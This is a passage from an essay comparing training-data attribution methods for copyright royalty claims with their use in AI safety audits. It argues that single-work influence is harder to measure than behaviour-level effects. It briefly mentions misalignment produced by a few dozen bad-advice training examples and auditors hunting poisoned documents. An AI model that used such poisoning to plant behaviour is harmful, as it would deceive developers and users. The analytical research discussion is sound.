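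There is a good case for using the same attribution tools in copyright disputes and safety audits. A stored gradient or an approximate Hessian is equally useful whether the query is a song or a dangerous reply, and an improvement made for one job can be used for the other. The retraining results from Jiao and colleagues fit this view, because gradient methods did well on both facts and safety once they were judged by how retraining changed the model.

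The argument doesn't reach infringement, because a court asks about copying and similarity, not about what the model would have written without the work.

The question is the right one for royalties, but it is harder to answer there than in a safety audit. An auditor who wants to know how often a model misbehaves can average over hundreds of answers, which removes much of the noise. A songwriter wants to know how much her song influenced one particular track. Averaging over many tracks would give her a more reliable figure, but only for her song's influence on the model in general, and two songs with the same average may have influenced completely different tracks.

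Limits on access could also affect the two jobs differently. Cheng and colleagues suggest that developers could protect their secrets by returning only results from data they are willing to disclose. This might be acceptable for checking facts, but in a royalty system it would leave undisclosed works without a share of the money, however influential they were.

### One work against thousands of examples

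The main argument against using the same method for both jobs is that an infringement claim concerns one work, while a behaviour may come from thousands of examples. A method can be adequate for an auditor but useless for a songwriter, because the combined effect of many examples can be much easier to measure than the effect of one. In the earlier example, measuring one song's effect took about 800 training runs with the song and 800 without it. If ten examples each had the same effect and the effects added up, 8 runs of each kind would be enough. With 100 examples, one run of each kind would be enough.

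The contrast is less sharp than it sounds. Copyright claims can involve many passages or works. A novel of 100,000 words fills roughly 270 passages of 500 tokens, a famous song may appear in the training data hundreds of times, and a class action by authors may cover half a million books. Behaviour can also come from very little data. Repeating 59 examples of bad advice during training produced most of the misalignment that the full dataset caused. An auditor looking for a handful of poisoned documents in a large corpus has much the same problem as the songwriter.

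But even when the numbers are equal, an auditor can choose which examples to remove. If removing any of several sets would fix the model, she needs to find only one of them, and she can ignore examples whose effects are hard to measure. A rights holder has to ask about her own work, even if the method measures its effect poorly. Success at finding harmful sets is therefore weak evidence that a method can value a particular work. Tests in which researchers choose the set in advance, such as leaving out one musician's catalogue at a time, provide better evidence, and current methods have done poorly in them.
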